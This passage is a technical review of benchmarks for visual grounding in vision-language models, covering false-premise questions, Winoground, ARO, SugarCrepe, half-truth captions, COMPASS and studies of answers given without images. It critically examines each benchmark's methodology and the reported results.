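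| Question | Example | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object | Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Absent lookalike | Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| False premise, unrelated object | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There is no television | 72.8% |
| False premise, lookalike | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

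The models almost always recognised the newspaper, but more than half of their answers to the last question gave a location for a magazine that was not in the image. Scores on that question ranged from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning.

Turning on reasoning in the five models that offer it lowered their average accuracy on the last question from 60.9% to 40.2%. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on this question concerned lookalikes that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the image had no license plate, concluded that it had to answer anyway, and gave the position of a sign. The model had perceived the scene correctly, so better vision would not have prevented the error.

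Wang, Cui and colleagues checked their labels and their automatic grader by hand on a sample of 200 answers. Of the 43 objects labeled visible, 41 (95.3%) were in the image, and of the 114 labeled absent, 113 (99.1%) were absent from it. The human verdicts matched those of the grader, Qwen3.5-Flash, on 95.5% of all answers and 92.0% of answers to the last question.

Qwen3.5-Plus also ranked first when a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers. On the last question, the ten models' average without reasoning fell from 45.2% to 42.4% under this grader, but Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the premise and then gave a location anyway, so its score depends on how strict the grader is. Using a second grader cannot rule out that Qwen3.5-Plus had an advantage because it chose the test pairs.

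These errors show that a model can use a sensible region for the wrong word. If a model's answer places the absent magazine in the lower half of the image, where the newspaper is, the newspaper's pixels may well have determined the answer. Across 50 pairs of answers, attention to the visible object during answer generation was 17.4% higher with the false premise than with the direct question. This fits the explanation, but hiding or moving the newspaper would be a better test.

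### Removing the object and asking again

Benchmarks provide better evidence of grounding when they include the same question before and after an image is edited. DO-Bench has no question about the expected object before it is erased, so a correct "no" may only reflect a tendency to answer "no". Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, answered "yes" to only 29% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for 60%.

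*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on images with an essential part missing and on the originals. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the lowest and highest possible share of cases in which the model was right on both versions.

| Model | Correct on the original | Correct after removal | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 66.9–70.3% |
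| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 50.8–57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 42.4–44.1% |

A model that is right about both the original and the edited image has changed its answer when the pixels of the part changed, as grounding requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed this stricter test in fewer than half of the cases, although its answers about the originals were almost perfect. In many of the failures, the model may have inferred the part from the rest of the object.

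## Benchmarks for attributes, relations and word order

A model can describe an image wrongly even when every object it names is present. If a photograph shows a white dog chasing a brown one, the caption "a brown dog chases a white dog" has the right animals, colours and action but swaps the dogs' colours. CHAIR and POPE would not catch this compositional error, because both check only whether objects are present. Other benchmarks therefore use captions that differ in how their words are combined.

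### Two images and two captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items written by four experts. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

A model scores all four combinations of caption and image. Let s(C, I) be its score for caption C with image I, where C₀ belongs to I₀ and C₁ to I₁. Three scores count how many items the model gets right:

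- **Text score:** the model picks the right caption for each image, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- **Image score:** the model picks the right image for each caption, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- **Group score:** all four inequalities hold.

If the four scores are random and independent, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities behind the text score have no number in common, so both hold in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of cases, and the same is true of the image score. The four inequalities behind the group score share numbers, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. They all hold only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs, which happens in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 ways to rank four numbers, or 1/6 of cases.

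| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA, joint encoder | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

No model that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image or group score. A result below chance may seem odd, but it follows if a model prefers one image whatever the caption. Suppose CLIP gives these scores:

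| | Image of plants around a bulb | Image of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The model picks the right caption for both images, but both captions score higher with the left image, so the model fails the item on the image and group scores. This probably happens often, because two captions with the same words get similar vectors, while the two photographs can differ in many ways that make one a better match for "plants" and "lightbulb".

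Thrush and colleagues also looked at word-level heatmaps from ViLT, a model that processes image and text together. In their example, the heatmaps for "brown dog" and "white dog" highlighted the brown dog equally. The model seemed to locate a dog without using the adjective.

Some Winoground items require more than matching words to the right things. *Investigating Failures in Visuolinguistic Compositionality* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) examined why models do so badly on the benchmark. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites findings that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text, some of it barely grammatical. These two categories contain at most 128 items. Even if all 32 items that CLIP got right were among the other 272, its group score on those would be 11.8%, still below chance. So the two categories make Winoground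 a less pure test of composition, but they don't explain CLIP's failure.

Other items require less of a model. In 26 of them, the swap changes the words' parts of speech or combines several changes, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these 26 was 80.8%, slightly above the human score, probably because words like "watch" and "present" suggest different things in the two captions. Its text score was only 22.8% on the 233 items that swap relations or attributes.

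### Why contrastive models can ignore word order

Winoground is too small to show which relations a model confuses, so *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), which has more than 50,000 test cases. Each case pairs an image with one correct caption and one or more wrong ones. For relations, the wrong caption swaps the two objects, as in "the grass is eating the horse". For attributes, it swaps the adjectives, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". Two word-order tasks use photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, each with its original caption and four versions with the words rearranged.

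| Task | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP's results are above chance but poor for such simple choices. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models like CLIP often behave like bags of words, treating a caption as an unordered collection of words. BLIP did better than CLIP on attributes, choosing the right ones in 88% of cases, but was no better on relations.

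Their explanation starts from CLIP's training objective, which is to pick an image's caption out of a batch of captions. If one photograph shows a horse eating grass and the others show kitchens, buses and beaches, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption. Word order would help only if the batch also contained a caption with the same words and a different meaning, which is rare.

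To test whether models need word order to match captions to images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in COCO's test captions and had each model find the caption for an image. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images with normal captions and 34.1% with shuffled ones. BLIP fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, but that understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct answers. Still, CLIP found a correct caption for about a third of the 5,000 images when every caption was scrambled, so it has clearly learned to match images and captions without much help from grammar.

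NegCLIP is their remedy. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and added a hard negative for every caption, a wrong caption made by swapping words or phrases in the true one. They also filled each batch with images that resemble one another. The loss for image i becomes

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s̃ᵢⱼ/τ)) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j, s̃ᵢⱼ its similarity to the altered version of caption j, and τ a scale that the model learns. A bag of words gives the true caption and its altered version the same score, so the loss can fall much further only if the text encoder starts to use word order. Fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives raised accuracy on relations only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the negatives.

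However, training on hard negatives did not help where both orders make sense, as in "the dog is to the left of the cat". NegCLIP was right in 99% of cases about "wearing" and 98% about "riding", but in only 50% of cases about "to the left of" and "to the right of". Its overall score is 81% only because the average gives each relation equal weight, although left and right make up 65% of the relation cases. If every case counted equally, NegCLIP could have scored at most 68%, even with no errors on the other relations.

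### Captions that give the answer away

A model that has learned which sentences are sensible can pass many of ARO's tests without the image, because it can reject captions such as "the shirt is wearing the man" from the text alone. NegCLIP's results are consistent with this. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". A preference for captions that name the foreground object first would produce both changes.

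A model can't score on Winoground by reading only the text, because it would prefer the same caption for both images in an item, get one of them wrong and score 0 on that item. ARO has only one image per case, so a model can use this shortcut there.

Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 that text-only models could exploit such differences in several benchmarks, and they built SugarCrepe to remove them. A language model writes fluent wrong captions, people check them, and a final step filters the test cases so that text-only models gain no advantage. NegCLIP's improvement is much smaller on SugarCrepe than on ARO, as a comparison of 19 contrastive models by Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, shows:

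| Model | ARO | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | What'sUp | Winoground, text score | Winoground, group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.5% | 76.8% | 59.7% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| NegCLIP | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 30.5% | 8.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 76.8% | 85.9% | 55.6% | 41.8% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| FSC-CLIP | 86.0% | 85.2% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 32.8% | 9.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 86.9% | 82.2% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 29.8% | 8.0% |

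The first four columns give image-to-text accuracy, the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct caption above the wrong ones, averaged over each benchmark's parts. The fifth appears to be Winoground's text score, because CLIP's 29.8% is close to the 30.8% that Thrush and colleagues measured. All the models in the rows below CLIP are versions of it fine-tuned on COCO to improve compositional understanding.

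NegCLIP scored 34 percentage points higher than CLIP on ARO and 6 points higher on SugarCrepe. CLIP had less room to improve on SugarCrepe, but NegCLIP also removed a smaller share of CLIP's errors there, about a quarter compared with two thirds on ARO. On What'sUp, which tests spatial relations, all 19 models scored between 39.9% and 44.0%. None of the fine-tuned models in the table has a Winoground group score near chance.

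Kargi and colleagues favour their own model, CS-CLIP, which has the best average over the 16 benchmarks they used, at 57.8% compared with 52.1% for CLIP. That average mixes tests with different chance levels, and CS-CLIP's figures come from the best of five training runs. Several benchmarks take their images from COCO or the related collection Visual Genome, so some of the gains may come from training on similar photographs.

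### Rejecting a correct paraphrase

If training always pairs a true caption with an altered, false one (a hard negative), a model may learn to reject any altered caption, including those that are still true (hard positives). A 2024 study by Kamath and colleagues, cited in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026), found that because the usual benchmarks contain no hard positives, they greatly overstate the gains from training with hard negatives.

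SugarCrepe++ adds a correct paraphrase to the SugarCrepe test. CE-CLIP, which was trained with hard negatives, scored 9.1 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe but 4.1 points lower on SugarCrepe++. Ranking models by SugarCrepe alone would therefore favour CE-CLIP, even though it is worse at matching images to paraphrases. Training with hard negatives doesn't always have this effect, since FSC-CLIP and CS-CLIP improved on both benchmarks.

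A model that rejects paraphrases is hard to audit. If its score falls when "a dog on a sofa" becomes "a dog under a sofa", the model may be responding to the dog's position in the image, or it may be penalising captions that look edited. Scoring "a dog on a couch" as well would help to separate these explanations, because that caption is edited but still true.

### Adding a wrong detail

A caption can also become wrong through an addition. If a photograph shows a dog on the ground, "a dog" is correct and "a dog on a skateboard" is a half-truth. Kargi and colleagues measured how often a model prefers the short correct description A to the half-truth A⁻:

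half-truth accuracy = share of cases with s(I, A) > s(I, A⁻)

A language model wrote the false additions, and the researchers checked all 1,437 of them against the images by hand. On 509 COCO cases with additions by Qwen3-8B, CLIP's accuracy was only 34.0%, compared with 50% for chance. The false addition raised the score in about two thirds of these cases. When the addition was a wrong relation, accuracy was 27.8%.

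This seems to contradict Moeller and colleagues, who found that CLIP's score fell in about 95% of cases when they replaced an object in a caption with a wrong one. But replacing an object also removes a correct word, whereas adding a detail leaves every correct word in place and, if the detail is plausible, may make the caption match the overall scene more closely. A caption's total score can thus rise because of a word that describes nothing in the image.

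A model could do well on half-truths just by preferring short captions. Kargi and colleagues therefore also added a true detail to each description A, giving A⁺, and counted how often the model scored A⁺ highest and A⁻ lowest of the three. Random scores would produce this order in 1/6 of cases.

| Model | A above A⁻ | A⁺ above A above A⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 34.0% | 18.9% |
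| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 32.2% |
| FSC-CLIP, trained on CC3M | 61.3% | 24.2% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 58.2% |

The control matters most for FSC-CLIP. In 37% of cases, the model ranked the short description above the half-truth but did not rank the description with the true addition above the short one. Many of its successes on half-truths therefore come from penalising additions whether or not they are true.

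CS-CLIP's training splits each caption into parts, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and contrasts each part with a slightly altered version. Its improvement is large but depends partly on which model generates the wrong details. When Mistral-8B generated the test's additions instead of Qwen3-8B, half-truth accuracy was 67.2%. When Mistral generated the training examples instead, accuracy on wrong relations in the Qwen test fell from 79.2% to 60.4%. The fine-tuning also lowered average image classification accuracy from 63.6% to 59.9%. CS-CLIP's Winoground scores barely differ from CLIP's, so a model can learn to reject wrong additions without learning to tell who does what to whom.

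### Parts judged separately and together

Long captions make compositional tests harder. A model might fail to recognise the individual parts, or it might recognise each part but lose track of them when they appear in one caption. In September 2026, Gandhi and colleagues tried to separate these two causes with COMPASS, which builds captions from Visual Genome's annotations of objects, attributes and relations.

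For a caption with N parts, they made N wrong versions, each with one part replaced. When judging the parts together, a model has to rank the full correct caption above all N wrong ones. When judging them separately, it compares a short caption for each part, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", with the same replacement, such as "There is a white sofa", and has to get all N comparisons right. The difference between the two success rates is the integration gap:

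Δ = success separately − success together

A positive gap means that the model does worse on the combined parts than on the separate ones. The table gives results for captions with four parts, each an object or an attribute. The last column is the fourth root of the success rate for separate parts, which would be the accuracy on a single part if errors were independent.

| Model | Together | Separately | Gap, in points | Implied accuracy per part |
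|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 35.1% | 37.0% | 1.9 | 78% |
| SigLIP 2 | 34.0% | 47.8% | 13.8 | 83% |
| NegCLIP | 39.6% | 35.5% | −4.1 | 77% |
| CE-CLIP | 51.8% | 31.6% | −20.2 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 26.4% | 43.3% | 16.9 | 81% |

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the most recent kind of model in the comparison, is built from a generative model but outputs vectors for search instead of text. It recognises single parts about as well as the others, but it found the full caption in only 26.4% of cases, close to the 20% that independent random scores for the five captions would give. Averaged over caption lengths, its gap was 11.9 points for objects with attributes, 7.3 for objects with relations and 5.3 for captions with all three.

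Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining parts does lower success but explains only some of the decline. That seems right for most models, because success on separate parts also falls steeply as captions grow. For Qwen3, this success rate fell from 63.9% with two parts to 13.6% with twelve. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right about each part 85% of the time gets all twelve right only 14% of the time.

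Small gaps between the separate and together settings are hard to interpret because their chance levels can differ. In the separate setting, random guessing succeeds in 1/2ᴺ of cases, or 6.3% for four parts. In the together setting, it succeeds in 1/(N + 1) of cases, or 20% for four parts, if each full caption gets its own random score. But if a caption's score is the sum of a random number for each part, the chance level is 1/2ᴺ in both settings. A model's gap therefore depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as on how well it combines parts.

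Gandhi and colleagues think CE-CLIP has a negative gap because its training taught it to use the context of the whole caption. It may instead recognise edited captions, as its poor result on paraphrases suggests. They checked for textual clues by comparing how predictable the correct and wrong captions were to GPT-2, a small language model. In captions with objects and attributes, the correct caption was more predictable in about 58% of random pairings, even against the wrong version closest to it. That clue is too weak to explain a 20-point gap, but edited captions might also stand out in other ways.

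COMPASS tests whether a model notices a wrong word, not binding, which is whether it attaches correct words to the right objects, as in the example of the two dogs. Its replacement words are absent from the annotations of the whole image, so a bag-of-words model could reject "a white sofa" because nothing in the room is white. ARO and Winoground do test binding because they only rearrange words that fit the image.

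In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used four wrong captions each time, which kept chance at 20%, and measured how each additional part affected accuracy. In captions with all three kinds of part, each additional attribute lowered Qwen3's accuracy on attributes by 3.2 points, and each additional object lowered its accuracy on objects by 1.9 points. But each additional object raised its accuracy on attributes by 2.0 points. The models seem to have particular trouble with several things of the same kind, which are also the easiest to confuse. Caption length alone would not explain this pattern, since any additional part makes a caption longer.

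An auditor who checks a long caption with a similarity score should therefore score its parts as well. If a wrong attribute barely changes the score of a 40-word description, comparing the scores of "a white sofa" and "a brown sofa" may still make the error obvious.

### Scoring models that write text

The low scores in this section come from models that output a matching score or a vector, and they do not carry over to generative models such as GPT or Gemini. Gandhi and colleagues point out that generative models may fail in different ways. Processing image and text together does not guarantee success either. VinVL does this and still scored below chance on Winoground's group score, though it is tiny by current standards.

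A comparison also depends on how the generative model gets its score. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* notes that such models are not straightforward to evaluate on Winoground. An obvious choice is the log-probability of the caption given the image, log P(C | I), but this includes the language prior. Suppose the image belongs to C₁, and that adding it raises the log-probability of C₀ from −10 to −9 and that of C₁ from −14 to −11. The model would pick C₀, the wrong caption. Subtracting the value without the image gives 1 for C₀ and 3 for C₁, so the model would pick C₁. Another option is to ask the model whether the caption matches the image and use the probability of "yes". A model's results can differ between these methods, so a report of its Winoground score should state the method.

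### From the right caption to the right region

If a model prefers "a brown dog chases a white dog" for a photograph of a white dog chasing a brown one, and the item is unambiguous, its score does not reflect the right binding. Success is harder to interpret because Winoground's two photographs usually differ in more than the relation in the captions. A model might match "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" to the right image because the picture looks like a terrarium advertisement, without using the position of the glass relative to the leaves.

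The 2024 benchmark VisMin reduces this problem by using pairs of images that differ only in a small change to an object, an attribute, a count or a spatial relation. As with the edited images in *MissingBench-Verified*, a model that is right about both images in a pair must have responded to the changed pixels, which is the strongest evidence of grounding that this format offers. In the comparison by Kargi and colleagues, CLIP's group score was 38.0% on VisMin and 7.8% on Winoground, though many of VisMin's changes only require recognising a different object or colour.

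Even a minimal edit can fail to show which image region the model matched to a word. Swapping the colours of the two dogs changes two regions, so a correct choice doesn't reveal whether the model used the chasing dog, the fleeing dog or both. An investigator would have to recolour one dog at a time or, for a contrastive model, compute scores for pairs of words and image regions to see which dog was matched to "brown".

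## Tests that withhold or contradict the image

An investigator can ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. This takes much less work than carefully making pairs of images that differ in one detail. The investigator can also replace the image with a blank one or an unrelated photograph. These tests don't require access to the model's internals, so they work on commercial models too.

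### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford asked frontier models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The questions, called Phantom-0, cover 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. A response counts as a mirage if GPT-5, acting as a judge, finds that it neither mentions that the image is missing nor expresses any uncertainty.

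All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a course page about the study, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. Asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

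A mirage rate measures how often a model responds as if it had an image when none was supplied. This matters when an upload can fail silently, but a model that describes a missing X-ray may still use one that is present.

Later studies added blank and mismatched images. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. Their detector, which uses CLIP to check whether the image fits the question, reduced the rate to 7.5%, but it can't show whether the model used an image that does fit. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training lowered the rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though the trained models also refused some questions with valid images. In the remaining mirages, the question was paired with a different real image of the right kind. These mismatches are hard to catch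 because a question such as "Is there a fracture?" fits any X-ray.

### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran four frontier models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Their mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%, and the benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

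These percentages look more dramatic than they are because the formula ignores chance. If a model gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right without images and 70% with them, its mirage score is 71%, although the text gave it no help at all. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

(accuracy without − c) / (accuracy with − c)

The table gives results for three of the models on MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) and MMMU-Pro (college subjects). The accuracies without images come from the study's reported counts of correct answers. The text below explains the last column.

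| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
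| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

MicroVQA questions have up to five options. Taking chance as 20% lowers GPT-5.1's score there from 71% to 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the improvement from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images and gained 37 points with them. Still, every model in the table did far better than chance without images, which means many of these questions can be answered from the text.

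The most extreme result came from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had a chance to learn the benchmark's patterns, so the comparison is little evidence about skill in reading X-rays. But the result does show that many answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options.

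GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if an image were present. The new prompt also asked for a written reason, so the change in prompt may explain some of the drop. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will probably miss some.

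### Removing the answerable questions

In B-Clean, the study's procedure for cleaning a benchmark, the investigator runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and tests the models with images on the rest. An optional step also removes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark. Without that step, B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

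Much of this could be luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those questions even if the text contained no clues. With four options, as in MMMU-Pro, the figure is 58%. Asking each question several times with the options reordered would help separate lucky guesses from answers that can be inferred from the text.

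Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes depend on gaps of two points or less on about 500 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The MicroVQA results are more worrying because, on the 240 questions that remained, the models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, about the same as random guessing.

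### When the answer stays the same

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the question can be answered from text, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Suppose we ask three hypothetical models "How many legs does this animal have?"

| Behaviour of the model | No image | Ordinary dog | Ordinary chicken | Dog with five legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
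| Recognises the animal and recalls its usual number of legs | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Counts the legs in the image, or answers "4" if there is none | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

On a benchmark of ordinary dogs, all three models would have a mirage score of 100%, even though the third counts legs whenever it can, because the text and the image lead to the same answer. This redundancy also flattens deletion curves. Testing whether a model ignores the image requires an image for which the answer suggested by the text is wrong. The chicken shows that the first model ignores the image, but only the altered dog shows that the second uses the image without using the region that contains the legs.

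Asadi and colleagues overlook this when they write that a system whose outputs barely change without the image is "by definition" not grounded in it. Elsewhere they say, more carefully, that they do not claim models never use images. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the study damning and links it to earlier criticism by the researcher Anh Totti Nguyen. The criticism of benchmarks is fair, but tests without images can't support a general conclusion about visual understanding.

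Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in hidden states while the image was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if it declined to answer without the image. On paraphrases of the same questions, a linear probe predicted the label with 72% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. But the invented model that counts legs would get the mirage-like label for every ordinary dog, so a probe can predict these labels without detecting neglect of the image. They acknowledge that the label is only a proxy. They also suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from false visual content in the hidden states, but leave a causal test to future work.

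### Hiding or replacing the object

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Without the image, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, so the models clearly use images on that benchmark. But with 75% of the image blacked out, accuracy was still 76–81%.

Lan and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that POPE is insensitive to lost visual detail, but the scores are less surprising than they look. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. A model that still answers "no" to all of these needs to recognise only 62% of the present objects to score 81%, and many of those present objects may still be partly visible.

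Their tests on single objects are more informative. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", they located the object automatically and blacked out either its exact pixels or the whole box around it. In a third version, Gemini 3 replaced the object with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Pixels black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
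| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" after masking may be a reasonable guess, because the black shape can still suggest the object. For example, a black box in a baseball player's hand may well cover a glove. Replacing the object with a different one is a stricter test because the new object contradicts the old answer. All six models answered "yes" less often after replacement than after masking, but still did so in 27% to 63% of cases. Unless the picture still contained another object of the same kind, these answers came from the rest of the scene or from a language prior.

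Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it in 11% of cases. When strong noise covered the image, Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" about 80% of the time, so they could use the option, though they never did without an image.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models with images that contradict what the models learned in training. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

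Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. They were right about the altered animals 2.1% of the time. Across all seven kinds of image, accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of answers were what prior knowledge would suggest, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo altered to have four.

The perfect scores on ordinary images are a weak control because a model can answer correctly by recalling the usual number. Removing the background is a better check because it keeps the altered object but removes clues to its usual appearance. Without the background, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of answers that followed prior knowledge fell to 35.1%. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. Prior knowledge therefore explains many of the errors, but the models were also poor at counting.

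Later models had similar trouble. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 15.1% of counting questions about edited images correctly and gave the answer prior knowledge would suggest on 84.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 19.5% and 73.7%. Results varied greatly by subject, and GPT-5 answered 85.1% of the questions about edited industrial images correctly.

Some of these errors may occur because the models can't see the detail. In an example from *BaseRSI* (2026), closed models answered "two" for a three-legged figure in every run. They answered "three" every time when given a closer view that represented the legs with 280 image tokens instead of 16. For a five-legged dog, changing only the procedure at the original resolution did not help, but the closer view did. Vo and colleagues had found that the resolution of the whole image hardly mattered. A close-up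 also removes surroundings that suggest the usual answer, so these results don't show whether low resolution or prior knowledge was the main obstacle.

### Where knowledge overrides vision

Better use of the image can't help a model count an extra leg if the leg never reaches the language model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested whether it does by redrawing pictures from the image tokens in a model's last layer. They trained the image decoder only on ordinary photographs, so it should not add a leg that the tokens don't encode. Three small models had almost never counted the altered animals' legs correctly, yet 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals had the altered number.

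The image positions therefore held the information, but it may not have reached the answer position, and even if it did, the model may not have been able to count the legs. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) bears more directly on the second possibility, because its probes could read the correct number of objects from early layers even when the model's answer was wrong.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five models on images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the strawberry is "here", the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry is "usually", they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the image. With an ordinary strawberry, they answered the "usually" question correctly more than 90% of the time.

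To find out what produces the "usual" answer, Lietzow and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads between runs that asked about the usual colour and runs that asked about the visible one. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had a strong effect. They then zeroed the heads that promoted the switch to the usual colour, doing so at the answer position and only for images where the model had answered both questions correctly. This changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the visible one. They conclude that the models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it with prior knowledge.

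The contrast partly results from how the researchers chose the heads. They changed only the question and kept the image the same, so the heads may respond to the word "usually" instead of settling a conflict between image and memory. When they chose heads by changing the image instead, switching those heads off altered up to 40.6% of answers about the visible colour. That is still less than 68%, but the asymmetry is smaller than in the main result.

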